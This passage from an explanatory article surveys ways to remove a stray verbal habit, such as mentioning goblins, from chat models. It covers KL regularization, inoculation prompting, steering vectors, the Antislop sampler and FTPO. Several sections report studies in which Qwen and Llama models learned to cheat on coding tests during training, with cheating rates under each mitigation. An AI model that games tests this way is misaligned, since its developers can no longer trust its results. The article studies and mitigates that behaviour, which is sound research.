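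Removing the reward stops later training from strengthening the habit but doesn't undo it. In the odds formula given earlier, it sets d to zero, so the odds of a goblin stay the same. To lower them, a developer would need a penalty, which makes d negative. With d/β = −3, the odds would fall by a factor of about 20. OpenAI doesn't mention using a penalty, and a crude one that applied to every goblin could teach the model to leave them out of fantasy games too.

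Filtering removes the examples that would otherwise pass the habit to the next model, but it can also remove good ones. As with "frog", some uses of "raccoon" and "pigeon" must be legitimate. If 1,000 training answers contain "raccoon" and 600 of them are about real raccoons, deleting every match would discard 600 useful answers to remove 400 metaphors. A careless search that also matched parts of words would discard even more good answers, since "progress" contains "ogre" and "controller" contains "troll".

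The model would still know what a raccoon is, because it learned that in pretraining, but it would have fewer examples of how to answer a question about one. OpenAI describes its aim as making goblins less likely to "over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts", which suggests that it wanted to keep appropriate mentions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the filter could distinguish those from inappropriate ones.

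Rewriting an answer is less drastic than deleting it. Boggia suggests pairing each overemphatic sentence with a plain paraphrase that keeps the content, so that "I am an architect of change" becomes a statement about working as a consultant. For goblins, the same method would replace "a little caching goblin" with "a caching fault" and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Somebody has to check the paraphrases, though, and a model that writes them may add quirks of its own.

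These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. The company could have repeated the affected training stages, but it doesn't discuss that option in its post.

GPT-5.6 was the next chance to see whether the repairs worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, ten weeks after the goblin post, introduces it as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The post's counts stop at GPT-5.5 because it predates GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The creature ban apparently disappeared from Codex's instructions, but this is only weak evidence that the habit had faded by then.

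A direct test would be to send the same few thousand requests to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, without the ban, and count the mentions of creatures in the replies. Even a large drop wouldn't show which repair caused it, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, and a new model differs from the last one in many other ways.

### Keeping a style inside its persona

OpenAI dropped the Nerdy persona. A developer who wanted to keep such a persona would need a way to train it without changing the others.

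Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the theory of a shared default persona, tested one such method, called persona-preserving regularization. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty if the model's answers under the default prompt drift away from what they were before:

loss = task loss + average over requests x of KL(f₀(· | default prompt, x) ‖ f(· | default prompt, x))

Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first, the task loss, is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, and it falls as the example answers become more likely under the training prompt. The second uses the KL divergence again, to compare f, the model in training, with f₀, a frozen copy from before training, when neither has a system prompt. The model can therefore learn to mention goblins under the training prompt without increasing the second term, as long as its answers without a system prompt stay the same.

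The researchers also tried a simpler version, called replay. They had the original model answer requests under the default prompt, then mixed those answers into the fine-tuning data. The case was hard for both versions because the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt under which the goblin habit had spread most widely.

| Model and method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
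|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the mentions of goblins under other prompts and none under the training prompt. It was a little less effective against cheating on code. For Llama, the rate of cheating under other prompts fell from 87.1 to 24.5 per cent.

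For reinforcement learning, the researchers reversed the KL divergence, so that it averages over answers that the model in training writes instead of answers that the original would write. This penalises a new habit much more heavily. Suppose the original mentions goblins in 0.1 per cent of default answers and the new model in 40 per cent. If the calculation considers only whether an answer contains the word, the penalty is about 0.50 before the reversal and about 2.09 after it.

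In the reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B could cheat on coding problems. The reversed penalty kept cheating at or below 0.2 per cent under all four test prompts. Accuracy under the training prompt was 38.0 per cent before training, 45.4 per cent after ordinary training and 44.2 per cent after training with the reversed penalty. A standard KL penalty, which limits how far the model changes under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7 per cent. Accuracy varies by several points from run to run, so the ranking of the methods by accuracy is less certain than the effect on cheating.

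Cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model discovered the trick less often and so had fewer chances to earn a reward for it. But if a developer wants a playful persona, the penalty might also slow the learning of playfulness. Nobody has published a version of this experiment that uses goblins instead of cheating.

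The method also preserves any habits the default persona already has. If OpenAI's models mentioned goblins by default before the Nerdy training began, as the early counts suggest, a penalty for drifting from that starting point would have preserved the habit. Developers would have to remove such habits from the default persona first.

### Asking for the habit during training

A simpler method leaves the training procedure alone and changes the prompts in the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave each training example a system prompt with an explicit request for the unwanted trait. When they removed the prompt after training, the model showed the trait much less than a model trained on the same answers without the request.

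In their simplest demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model carried both habits over to ordinary chat. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, its replies to ordinary requests were in English, often still in capitals, even though every training answer was in Spanish.

Developers don't have to add the prompt to every example. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the resulting model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. Adding the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. A developer could similarly search a dataset for out-of-place mentions of goblins and add "You mention goblins whenever you can" to those examples only. The model would still learn from everything else in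 them.

The likely reason is that a trait the prompt already requests is less surprising and so changes the weights less. To test this idea, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. The effect was weaker for a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation may be incomplete.

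*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, contains an experiment closer to the Nerdy case. The training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt included a request for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. The prompt needs to be chosen carefully, because training could push a trait below its original level if the prompt brought it out more strongly than the training favoured it.

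Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its habit of writing in capitals, though this didn't happen with Qwen. A single word can change how well inoculation works. In one test by Tan and colleagues, prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than prompts that mentioned only being "evil". Inoculated traits also return easily if a later prompt asks for them. This is a serious weakness when the trait is writing insecure code, but an advantage when the trait is mentioning goblins, because a user designing a dungeon can still ask for them.

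The results are weaker in reinforcement learning. In their coding experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested inoculation by training Qwen3-4B under a prompt that encouraged cheating. With no system prompt, the trained model then cheated in 23.3 per cent of answers, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary training. Under the other three prompts, it still cheated in 39.1 to 45.1 per cent. The standard deviations ranged from about 10 to 17 points, so results varied widely between runs. Most of the gain in accuracy also disappeared.

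Inoculation may sometimes fail because of the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier research which found that inoculation works better when the prompt strongly elicits the trait. The paper's prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Its researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." A verbal quirk should be easier to inoculate against, because chatbots rarely refuse to mention goblins.

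### Steering with persona vectors

Developers can also steer the model's activations while it runs. As in the self-report method described earlier, the difference between two average activations, here from text with and without the trait, gives a direction v. While the model writes, the software moves each activation away from that direction:

new activation = activation − c × v

The number c sets the strength. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this approach to character traits such as sycophancy. They also proposed "preventative steering", which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training but not afterwards. The reasoning is that if the push already supplies the trait, training doesn't need to build it into the weights.

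Boggia proposes subtracting a direction for the "not X but Y" habit but doesn't test the idea. Subtracting it would take very little extra computing, and a developer could change c from one request to the next. The main danger is that a direction often represents more than its name suggests. If a developer found a "goblin direction" by comparing "a little caching goblin" with "a caching fault", subtracting it might remove every joke. Comparing "a little caching goblin" with "a little caching hiccup" would isolate the creature better, since both phrases are playful. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses GPT-5.5 through the API can't do it.

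### Blocking words as the model picks them

The most direct way to stop a word is to intervene when the software chooses the next token. The simplest method, logit bias, subtracts a fixed amount from the token's logit, and subtracting 100 effectively bans the token.

A smaller subtraction leaves some room for legitimate uses. If a token has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming next, subtracting 4 cuts that to about 0.002 per cent. If the user has asked for a story about a goblin and the token has a 99 per cent chance, the same subtraction leaves it at 64 per cent, but the model writes something else in about a third of the places where the word belongs.

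Banning tokens causes a further problem because many tokens are only parts of words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with it. Banning phrases this way is worse, since a phrase like "voice barely above a whisper" begins with an ordinary word.

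Their own program, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole word or phrase has appeared. It then works backwards:

1. It returns to the point where the phrase began.
2. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
3. It discards any token whose probability is too far below that of the best remaining one, and picks again from the rest.
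4. If the same token wins anyway, the program lets the phrase stand.

Suppose s is 0.2, so the penalty divides the probability of "goblin" by 100, and the program discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. In a bug report, "goblin" might have a probability of 0.30 and "fault" 0.25. The penalty reduces "goblin" to 0.003, far below a tenth of 0.25, so the program discards it. In a story about a goblin king, "goblin" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token 0.0005. The penalty reduces "goblin" to 0.0099, but it is still about 20 times as likely as the other token, so the program keeps it.

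The sampler checks whether the model had a good alternative to "goblin", which often amounts to judging whether a goblin is relevant. At a strength of 0.4, it removed about 90 per cent of the listed phrases from ordinary stories and allowed all of them when the request explicitly called for them. It can also search for sentence patterns, and it reduced "It's not X, it's Y" to zero in one small model. A rewording that the search pattern doesn't cover would still get through.

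Backtracking slows generation because the sampler discards the text after the point it returns to. The sampler cut generation speed by 69 per cent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000. A list of six creatures would trigger backtracking far less often.

### Training the ban into the weights

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues used the sampler to produce training data. Each time it rejects a phrase, it records the text so far, the rejected token and the alternatives. In one example, the model is about to name a princess "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". Gemma 3 12B uses the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

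The usual way to train a model on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text without a separate reward model. The researchers compared DPO with their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). FTPO raises the logits of several alternatives relative to the rejected token and stops once they lead by a set margin. A penalty keeps the logits of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

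They tested both on Gemma 3 12B with story prompts. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. The vocabulary measure is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Method and number of banned patterns | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
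| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the original model for quality. Plain token bans did worst. With 8,000 patterns banned, quality fell to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

FTPO's side effects were small because the margin stopped training in time. When the researchers turned off the margin in a separate test, the method removed 98 per cent of the patterns, but writing quality collapsed to 19.6. FTPO removed only 66 per cent of the patterns on Llama 3.3 70B, because that model was easily damaged and the researchers trained only its last layer. The quality scores are only a rough guide to how a coding agent would fare, since language models graded all the writing and all the prompts asked for fiction.

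Boggia reached a similar conclusion about DPO with much less data. Boggia tried to reduce Qwen2.5-7B's use of the Italian "not X but Y" pattern with an adapter. Training the adapter with DPO on 570 pairs increased the pattern from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers reduced it from 75.4 to 1.7.

That is well below the human rate of roughly 12 to 14, so Boggia tried running the adapter at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, argumentative essays used the pattern 12.3 times per 10,000 words, close to the human rate. The same setting doesn't work for every genre. The pattern had already disappeared from speeches at half strength, while in promotional text it rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength. Boggia used only two prompts per genre, so these figures could easily shift in a larger test, and checked only informally whether the adapter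 changed the meaning of the text.

Other methods that took little effort did nearly as well. On three Claude models, a one-line instruction reduced the Italian pattern by 72 per cent in speeches and 70 per cent in arguments, bringing both close to the human rate. Generating six answers and keeping the one with the fewest uses cut the pattern by about two-thirds. Having a model rewrite each draft removed it completely, but required a second pass for every answer. A developer might reasonably try an instruction for a habit like this one before training anything.

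### Choosing a repair

A developer can combine methods. A prompt can reduce a quirk on launch day, a small round of fine-tuning can follow, and a corrected reward can keep the next model from learning the same habit. Word selection is most useful for a short list of expressions that must almost never appear, or for cleaning a model's answers before they become training data.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Is the habit itself removed? |
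|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Takes effect in minutes | Only conversations that include the instruction | Substitutes; lost legitimate uses | No |
| Word selection | Needs no training, but backtracking slows every answer | Only products that run the software | Synonyms; damage to other words if the ban is crude | No |
| Fine-tuning | Needs new examples and another round of training | Every product that uses the new weights | Changed meaning or poorer vocabulary if training goes too far | Largely, for the patterns in the examples |
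| Reward repair | Waits for the next training run | Later models, under every persona | May lose the style that the reward encouraged | It stops growing, but old training data can still pass it on |
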